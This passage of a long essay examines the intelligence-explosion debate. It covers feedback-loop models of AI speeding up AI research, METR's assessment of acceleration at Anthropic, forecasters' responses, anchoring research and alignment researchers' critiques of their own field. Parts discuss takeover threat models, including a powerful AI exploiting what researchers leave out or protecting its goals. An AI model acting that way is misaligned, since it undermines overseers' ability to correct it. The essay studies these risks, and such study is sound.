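Yudkowsky was right that perfectly steady progress requires one exact value, which in this model is r = 1. But a value slightly above or below 1 makes little difference for a long time. At 1.2 the software improves a thousandfold in three years, which is alarming but slow enough for people to notice and respond. At 0.8 it keeps improving, but more slowly. A takeoff within weeks needs a much higher r or a very short first doubling.

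Eth and Davidson estimate r from past progress. If the research effort doubles every twelve months and software doubles every ten, r is 12/10, or 1.2. They find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort grew, which would put r above 1. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers, who also had more computing power for experiments every year. If the extra computing power contributed to the progress, the true effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and r is lower than their estimate.

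### What computing power does to the loop

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of computers can run only so many at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same computers, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If r is 1.2 and better software multiplies only the labour, each doubling of the software makes research 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55) instead of twice as fast. The next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.22 times as long (1.78 / 1.46), and progress slows down. The loop would accelerate only if r were above about 1.8 (1 / 0.55).

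Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need. If every doubling in efficiency let the same computers run twice as many experiments, computing power would no longer limit the loop and the original figure of 0.89 would return. The truth may well lie somewhere in between. Some algorithms may also work only at a large scale, so researchers can't discover them through small experiments.

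Training a new model can also take months, so developers can't improve their AI every eight days if each improvement needs a new training run. Algorithmic progress may shorten these runs, and Eth and Davidson think the first AI to fully automate AI research could lead to dramatically better systems within months. On their model, the timescale of hours to weeks is therefore the hardest of the five claims to defend, even though they think an explosion is more likely than not once AI research is fully automated.

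### Measuring the loop

In early 2025 there was good evidence that AI slowed programmers down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked software developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). A year later, METR (2026) thought that AI probably made developers faster, but called its new data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

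Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagreed. The amount of code is also a poor measure of productivity because an AI can easily write more than a task needs.

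METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's published case about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and earlier work by METR had found that people are bad at answering such surveys accurately.

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

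METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
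|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

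Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and other work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Outsiders can't check METR's central judgement, though none of this suggests that it is wrong. They can check the benchmark evidence, which on its own is also consistent with a much smaller change.

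Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid giving away information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, because secrecy would be pointless if one project's improvements were useless to the others. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to keep an AI's improvements inside one project. Companies' efforts to keep their improvements secret could now have the same effect, but the project would be an enormous company rather than the small team that Byrnes recalls.

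### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of ability had accelerated since 2023, and that the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as for other models. The first reasoning models were available for only part of METR's earlier period, so some of the later speed-up may come from them.

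METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli objects that companies also use computing power to test ideas, and that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of it once AI made its researchers more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace with labour alone takes about 3.5 times the labour. If the company also doubles its computing power for research, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 per cent. The objection is good, but it partly depends on how we assign credit. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made them more useful, AI was still a cause.

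Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, using the overall pace of progress to infer how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If each had contributed half and training runs grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up from labour alone must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because each further discovery takes more work, she guesses the true figure is now about ten. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelve, but their answers have the same weakness as the survey METR criticised in May. If the computing power for experiments grew as much as Tadepalli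 thinks, the labour speed-up could be much smaller.

AI can speed up research this much even though METR found that it could not yet make major contributions entirely on its own. An assistant that writes code, runs experiments and finds mistakes can save researchers a great deal of time without having the best ideas.

At Anthropic, people use one model to help them build the next. This loop is weaker than the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, in which an AI rewrites itself, but it now seems to exist, and METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop it from strengthening over the next year. Employees also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions by itself.

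### How forecasters reacted

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they had expected, which he thinks the evidence strongly supports. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, for which he finds only moderate evidence. A loop can fully automate AI research without accelerating progress all the way to superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's progress rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless unless computing power grows faster, but that a shortage of computers could still slow the loop later. His claim about extra labour depends on the answer to Tadepalli's question, because it assumes that growth in computing power for research had not also sped up.

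In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved.

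METR's assessment changed these forecasts within days. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of a doubling, it multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group is responding to evidence, but it moved its forecast this far on one estimate and will have to move it back if that estimate turns out to be too high.

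Other well-informed people are much less convinced. Naam (2026) presented a sceptic's view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, less than six weeks before METR published. The blogger Noah Smith had asked him for the piece because belief in a "fast takeoff" had become widespread among people who work on AI. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that even a 20 per cent chance calls for a serious plan.

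Forecasters' surprise also bears on the claim that there would be little warning. The original version of the claim, in which a superintelligence emerges from a basement, has failed because the public has watched AI improve for years. Anthropic even has a policy that defines a warning sign as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors in November that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

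But a warning helps only people who can see it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could reasonably see a single jump in ability and otherwise no change in the trend. The acceleration became clear once METR included Anthropic's internal models. So a weaker version of the claim still stands: outsiders may learn about the decisive stage late, and only if a company lets them look.

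### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams examines the view that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world. He observes that each part of this view predicts a direction of change, as well as its speed and scale. He is sympathetic to sceptics, partly because extraordinary changes are rare, but he thinks their best arguments show only that the changes will be slower, more uneven or smaller than believers expect. The direction could still be right, and he thinks this matters enormously.

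Some forecasting results support Williams. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has also held up well. People who took the prospect of rapid AI progress seriously were at least preparing for something that happened.

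Still, getting the direction right is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's hard-takeoff account to those of Good, Hanson and Christiano, who also expected machines to speed up progress. His account differed in predicting a very fast takeoff, driven by a small project, with computing power playing a minor role, and those predictions have done badly.

Speed also affects what people should do. If takeoff lasts a few days, governments won't have time to respond, and only preparations completed beforehand will help. If it lasts two years, outside inspections, new laws and a negotiated slowdown all become possible. Someone who is right that AI will improve itself but wrong about the pace could easily recommend the wrong policy. Those who defend the claim that AI will improve itself also need to say how much delay they will excuse. If AI's contribution to AI research stays near its present level for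 several years while models and computers keep improving, the gains won't be compounding, and believers will have been wrong about more than the timing.

Williams's argument works best for the feedback loop. Anyone who measured the loop's effect in early 2025 could have found that AI made programmers slower, and might have concluded that the idea was more speculation from 2008. That would have been a fair judgement of the tools of the time but a poor reason to dismiss the loop altogether, since the idea was about what better tools would do. The idea has since recovered, as Lakatos thought a research programme could.

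### Planning for a single attempt

If an AI could become superintelligent within days, its designers would have to give it the right goals before they switched it on. That belief shaped the early researchers' work. In 2006 the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was openly seeking money to build a self-improving AI itself. In the 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". Since a mistake would be permanent, the institute's researchers wanted mathematical guarantees and placed little trust in experiments on weaker systems, whose flaws might not be the ones that mattered.

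In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an AI could be sure that a rewritten version of itself would be safe. Suppose the AI acts only when it can prove that an action is good, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It has to trust the successor's proofs. But no consistent system of mathematics that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI can approve only successors that reason with weaker rules than its own. This problem is urgent only if an AI takes off by rewriting itself, and it has little to do with how companies train language models. Related work on reasoning under mathematical uncertainty led in 2016 to logical induction, a way to give sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This by-product is valid whether or not any AI ever takes off.

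The preference for guarantees did little harm at first, because in 2008 there were no general AI systems to test ideas on. It did more harm as neural networks improved. Christiano, who expected gradual change, worked on methods that developers could try on existing systems and correct as they went. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where, as Patel recounts, he invented a method of training models with human feedback. Companies have since used it on a very large number of models. The method doesn't guarantee anything about a superintelligence, but it has let researchers see many failures while they could still fix them. People who assumed there would be only one attempt had a reason to regard such experience as nearly worthless.

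The feedback-loop claim has had more practical results than the plan for a single attempt. Anthropic's threshold exists because people worried that AI would take over AI research, and METR spent eleven weeks measuring something that few people would otherwise have considered a safety risk. Companies would probably have tracked their own productivity anyway, for commercial reasons, but would have had much less reason to let an outside group study it. These results required people to believe only that AI could speed up AI research, not in a basement project or a takeoff within hours.

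Trial and error also takes time, and a faster loop leaves less of it. If models improve at twice the old pace and researchers need six months to find and correct a fault, the models will have made what used to be a year's progress before the correction is ready. Christiano, a leading advocate of gradual takeoff, now also worries that people may not get enough attempts. He expects fixes for today's faults to help for only the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems themselves will solve the problem during the explosion. He therefore wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

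## How an early idea can hold a field back

Christiano changed his mind about how many attempts people will get. Many people find it harder to move away from an idea they started with, and a whole field can have the same difficulty. Anchoring, a term from experiments on how people estimate numbers, means staying too close to a starting idea when later evidence calls for a larger change.

### A starting number

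In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

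People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Two groups of students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 for students who saw the numbers in rising order and 2,250 for those who saw them in falling order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

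The wheel experiment is famous because the number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant, but the evidence for anchoring is weakest in such cases. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, though the evidence suggested that the effect was weaker or absent when the number was random or when people had an incentive to be accurate. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, a review of replication attempts, reports a similar pattern. The effect appeared clearly in a study of about 5,000 people who received ordinary high or low figures, but not in two studies where experimenters openly rolled dice to choose the figure.

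The review suggests that people may reasonably treat an experimenter's figure as a hint. This would explain why the effect is large for the number of babies born each day, which few people know anything about, and small for the distance from San Francisco to New York. Early ideas about AI are more like hints than the number on a wheel, because they came with arguments. Newcomers who knew little about advanced AI were right to give them a lot of weight. If people made a mistake, it was adjusting too little when better evidence arrived later. The experiments lasted minutes, so they are only indirect evidence about beliefs that people hold for twenty years.

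Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain errors about events with several parts. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 per cent red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red. The probability of seven in a row is only 0.9⁷, or 0.48, but people seem to start from the 0.9 and adjust too little. They also underestimate the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10 per cent red, which is 0.52. Someone who starts from a detailed story about an AI takeover may likewise overrate that story, because each step sounds likely, and underrate the chance that something else goes wrong.

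### A known solution

A frame influences what people look for as well as what they estimate. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a study of this that used a chess position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked strong players for the shortest solution. All of them quickly saw the familiar one and said they were looking for something shorter. The researchers then gave those who didn't find it the same position with one piece moved, so that the familiar solution no longer worked.

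| Player's level | Found the short solution with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | Not tested | 0% |

When the familiar solution was on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. The two groups are three standard deviations apart in strength, so the weaker player would almost never win a game.

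Bilalić and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. The players believed they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the solution they already had, and they had no way of noticing this themselves.

Among the strong players in the table, those with more expertise were less rigid. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by the same three psychologists, reports that the most expert players were the least prone to the effect. It also describes an earlier experiment in which ten of twelve players missed two shorter solutions after practising a longer one. When the players practised one of the shorter solutions and tried the problem again, they found that solution but still missed the other. Researchers who replace the utility maximiser with a better picture could likewise overlook a third picture.

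### A dominant scientist

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a related idea about more ordinary research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

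After a scientist died, their co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer articles in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published about 8.6 per cent more. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and much of the growth came from articles that did not cite the dead scientist. Outsiders published about 38 per cent more articles that reached the most-cited 1 per cent, while the number of little-cited articles hardly changed.

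The scientists had rarely kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels reviewing government grant applications, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a leading figure. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. It seemed smaller in subfields where researchers shared methods closely or often wrote together, though these differences were not statistically significant.

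The results don't show that science as a whole would gain if leading figures had less influence. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their articles in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. They also didn't usually overturn the subfield's accepted ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a leader's control may help early in a field, when people need shared assumptions to build on one another's work. Alignment research was at that stage in the 2000s. It has also had too few leading figures for anyone to repeat the study there, and it never depended on government grants and journals as medicine does.

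### Agreeing too soon

Researchers can settle on the wrong idea even when nobody dominates them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) ran a computer simulation of scientists choosing between competing methods. Each scientist uses whichever method looks best so far, judging by their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the better method happens to do badly at first and everyone hears about it, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it takes longer to reach the right answer.

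In a simple example, an old treatment works for half of patients and a new one for 60 per cent, but the doctors don't know the second figure. Three doctors each give the new treatment to ten patients and will abandon it if it works for fewer than half.

If the three doctors pool their results, there is a 0.10 probability that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover, in which case all three give up the better treatment permanently. If each doctor looks only at their own ten patients, each has a 0.17 chance of giving it up, and the chance that all three do is 0.17³, or about 0.005. But there is a 0.42 chance that at least one of them goes back to the worse treatment, and that doctor's patients will suffer until the others have enough results to change the doctor's mind.

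Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how much this result depends on the numbers in the simulation. They found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, the experiments are small, or the methods are nearly equally good. The three doctors should likewise share everything if each treats 100 patients, because the chance that the pooled results mislead them then falls below one in a thousand.

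Strong initial convictions can also keep a neglected idea alive, since a few stubborn people can continue working on it after everyone else has dropped it. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman notes that such convictions have the same effect as limited information. He warns that strong convictions and limited information together make disagreement last too long, so that the community never settles on the better theory.

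Early alignment research met some of the conditions in which fast sharing does harm. It had a very hard problem and few researchers, many of whom read the same blogs. But the scientists in the simulation share experimental results, while alignment researchers in the 2000s had almost none and shared arguments instead. A persuasive argument could make a small group agree too soon, but the simulation isn't evidence that this happened.

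### What the alignment literature shows

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case that alignment researchers kept an assumption for too long. They argue that most of the field treats human values as preferences that a utility function can represent. On this view, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, a rational AI maximises expected utility, and an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

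They describe a common formula for learning what someone wants from what they choose:

probability of choosing c ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 and coffee a utility of 0. The person chooses tea 50 per cent of the time if β is 0, 73 per cent if it is 1 and 95 per cent if it is 3. The formula treats every departure from the best choice as random. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as anchoring, and an AI that relies on the formula may take such a mistake for a preference. The formula also assumes that people can compare any two options on one scale, but they may be unable to compare a Fabergé egg and a wedding album that way.

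Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects agree on those standards. They point out that critics, including Shah and Thornley, have questioned parts of the preference-based approach since 2018, but think most alignment work still doesn't reflect their criticism.

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked for the same assumption in 94 papers. Most of the papers did not define values, and they relied heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. This is good evidence that the habit is common, but it is not an independent test, because Ahmed and colleagues took the idea from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and chose influential papers to examine.

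Neither work establishes why the assumption lasted. A person can compare two answers from a language model in seconds, and training on such comparisons has worked well enough for companies to use it widely. That alone could explain the papers' reliance on preferences. Economists had also treated values as preferences long before alignment research existed. And a developer can train a model on human preferences without expecting it to become a utility maximiser, so the continued use of preferences is weak evidence that the idea of AI as a utility maximiser also lasted.

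Researchers also seem to have moved on. In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, Peli Grietzer (2024) describes what the institute calls the Berkeley Model of Alignment, which divides advanced AI agents into those that have a human utility function and those that are motivated to take over. Grietzer says the model's assumptions had become less dominant in technical research but still influenced how people thought about strategy. If so, the model lost influence first where researchers could test it against real systems.

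### Names that assume the answer

Grietzer thinks the phrase "the alignment problem" is part of the difficulty. People use it for at least six different problems, such as preventing an AI takeover, making an AI's reasoning understandable and getting an AI to do a task as specified. Talking about one problem encourages people to expect one solution. It also lets two researchers disagree about which problem matters most without noticing that they disagree.

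The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made a similar complaint in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He observed that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", assuming that the programs did what they only hoped they would do. He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood something. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

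Alignment researchers use several words of this kind. "Reward" suggests something that a system wants, but a system need not want its training signal. Someone who calls a model's tendency a "goal" may then assume that the model will protect it. McDermott's test is to describe the tendency in neutral words and see how much of the argument remains. Hägele and colleagues did something like this when they switched to the term "error-incoherence". A loaded name can still be accurate, as "goal" would be if models do turn out to protect those tendencies.

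### Anchored or convinced?

The 2024 LessWrong post *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes first-hand how its author held on to a belief for social reasons. While reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the author noticed how much its argument relied on utility maximisation. For example, Bostrom imagined a programmer who gives an AI a formal test of success and leaves it to search for anything that passes. By 2024, programmers could instead describe what they wanted in ordinary English, and models usually interpreted it correctly.

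The author admits to spending months looking for reasons to think language models were extremely dangerous, in order to keep a high estimate of the chance of human extinction, partly from embarrassment and fear of losing status among friends. The author was defending that estimate rather than the maximiser picture itself, but thinks many high estimates came from the picture. The friends didn't reject the author in the end. The post is candid, but it is one person's recollection. Its author accepts that wishful thinking may have influenced the new view too, and that other people may have better evidence.

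Researchers may have kept the early ideas because they thought them correct. Many published their reasons and answered critics at length. Their main claims were also about systems far more capable than any that existed, so the behaviour of GPT-3 could not settle whether those claims were true.

A mistaken argument can also hold a field back when nobody is biased. If researchers assumed complete preferences because they believed a theorem required it, they were reasoning sensibly from a false premise. In that case, they should have become less confident once Thornley pointed out the gap. Some of his readers instead offered other arguments for the same conclusion. This may be a sign of anchoring, or they may have had those reasons from the start.

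One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask people in advance how much a possible result should change their minds. Suppose a researcher gives an idea an 80 per cent chance of being true, and agrees that a certain result is twice as likely if the idea is false as if it is true. If that result arrives, the odds should fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or a probability of 67 per cent. A researcher who goes down only to 78 per cent has adjusted too little by their own standard. Without the earlier agreement, the researcher could say that the result was weak evidence.

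It also matters whether people respond as readily to evidence against their ideas as to evidence for them. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment, but the assessment supported the group's general view. An equally quick change after an assessment that contradicted that view would be better evidence that the group isn't anchored to it.

Researchers could test the effect of starting points directly by giving newcomers the same readings in a random order, so that half begin with *Superintelligence* and half with an account of how language models work. If the two groups still disagree after reading everything, the order has influenced them. Comparing people who joined the field before and after 2020 would be easier but less convincing, since people tend to join a field whose ideas they already find plausible. To detect social pressure, researchers could use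 a survey to compare what people in the field say anonymously with what they say under their own names.

Anchoring probably affected some people in alignment research, since it affects people nearly everywhere. It is much less clear from the current evidence that anchoring delayed the field as a whole, because the published arguments are at least as consistent with researchers sincerely believing their ideas.

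### Epistemological vigilance

Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, proposes that researchers make a habit of stating and questioning their assumptions. The French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron had taken the term "epistemological vigilance" from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. In Shimi's example of what they wanted to prevent, a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories the researcher has chosen, then takes the result as proof that the categories are real.

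Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing, and that might fail for a very powerful AI.

| Assumption | What it means | Why Shimi thinks it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Designers can estimate the largest force they must deal with | Nobody knows a useful limit on what an AI could do |
| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | AI systems that powerful do not exist yet |
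| Iteration | People can fail safely and try again | One failure could be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity | What a system might do now is a guide to what it will do later | A powerful AI would bring about outcomes that are now very unlikely |
| Closedness | Researchers can study the system apart from its surroundings | The AI could exploit whatever they left out |
| Newtonian reactions | A push has a simple, predictable effect | The AI could find another way to the same result |

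The Apollo programme's engineers relied heavily on iteration. Their engines and metal parts failed constantly in tests, and they kept making changes until the failures stopped. Shimi worries that people will rely on the six assumptions without debate, but doesn't insist that the assumptions are false.

The list is useful but one-sided. All six are assumptions of ordinary science and engineering, and the reasons for doubting them mostly come from the early picture of AI, in which a system pursues its aims so forcefully that people may get only one attempt. According to the post, Conjecture, the company where it originated, expects all six to fail by default. A researcher anchored on the early picture could work through the whole table without questioning that picture. To be consistent, the list would also need to include the assumptions that advanced AI will push single-mindedly towards particular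 outcomes and that its abilities will grow too fast for people to learn from failures.

The chess experiments give reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. The Candidate Masters sincerely tried to find another solution but found none until the researchers moved a piece. Even then the old solution slowed them down. They took 78 seconds on average to find the short solution, while similar players who had never seen the first position took 37.

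Researchers can set aside an assumption for a while. A group that normally treats AI as a maximiser could spend a month explaining a model's behaviour without mentioning goals or utility, and a group that dislikes that idea could spend a month explaining the behaviour only in those terms. They could then compare which account better predicted what the model did next.

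## How alignment researchers judge their own early ideas

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether their field kept its early ideas too long or gave them up too soon. Some who proposed those ideas also say that critics have misread them and cite evidence that doesn't count against them.

### Productive mistakes

In Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Shimi says he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, but he thinks the field is making progress anyway. He reasons that scientists rarely solve a big problem with one clear insight. They usually build on partly wrong ideas, each of which reveals some evidence that the others missed. He concludes that a field with no adequate idea should try many different inadequate ones and learn from them quickly.

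Shimi adapts the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimi's other examples include Copernicus, whose system at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's, and Einstein, who drew on many unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism.

Shimi finds the same pattern in alignment research. He suspected that Turner's theorems about power leave out how agents spend it, and that they may count goals differently from how anyone selects them in practice. But he valued the theorems because the formal argument made such gaps easier to see. Thorstad's later Dreamland example supports him, since Thorstad could construct it only because Turner and colleagues had said exactly what they were counting. Shimi wants a variety of answers, but he also praises the researchers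 on his list for understanding instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, so he takes much of the early framework for granted.

One reader of Shimi's essay replied that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too". Suppose researchers propose 1,000 ideas and 20 turn out to be valuable, and that 15 of those 20 looked bad at first, as did 900 of the other 980. Although most of the valuable ideas looked bad, an idea that looked bad was still less likely to be valuable (15 of 915, or 1.6 per cent) than one that looked good (5 of 85, or 5.9 per cent). Shimi accepts that most odd ideas will fail, but the essay doesn't answer the reader's question of whether the few good ones had anything in common that people could have recognised at the time.

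The same reader pointed out that in the history of science an idea only has to be useful for something, whereas alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. Prout's supporters improved chemical purification, but people studying radioactivity explained chlorine's weight. This difficulty is more serious for Shimi than the low success rate, because results useful elsewhere won't make an AI safe. Still, nobody has a proposal that clearly works, so researchers who refused to work on inadequate ideas would have nothing to work on.

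Another reader warned that the alignment problem may have no solution. Mathematicians looked for a general formula for fifth-degree equations until they proved that none exists using only arithmetic and roots. This reader wanted at least a few people to look for a similar proof about alignment, and reported that Shimi was open to the idea.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks they work on easy problems instead of the ones humanity must solve to survive.

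He explains this partly by selection. In his example, Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't trust their own sensors. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. He produces some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

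Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and each year 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second give up. After three years about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one, whichever problem mattered more. Wentworth says the easy problems could be the right ones under this model, so the model explains how a field might drift but isn't evidence that the field has gone wrong. He mostly assumes that it has and refers readers to arguments elsewhere.

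He also thinks newcomers flinch when they first see how hard the real problem is, then find reasons to work on something else. If someone argues them out of one reason, he expects them to find another. His diagnosis is hard to refute, because researchers with good reasons for studying current models would also give reasons. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics PhD and letting them form a mostly separate community.

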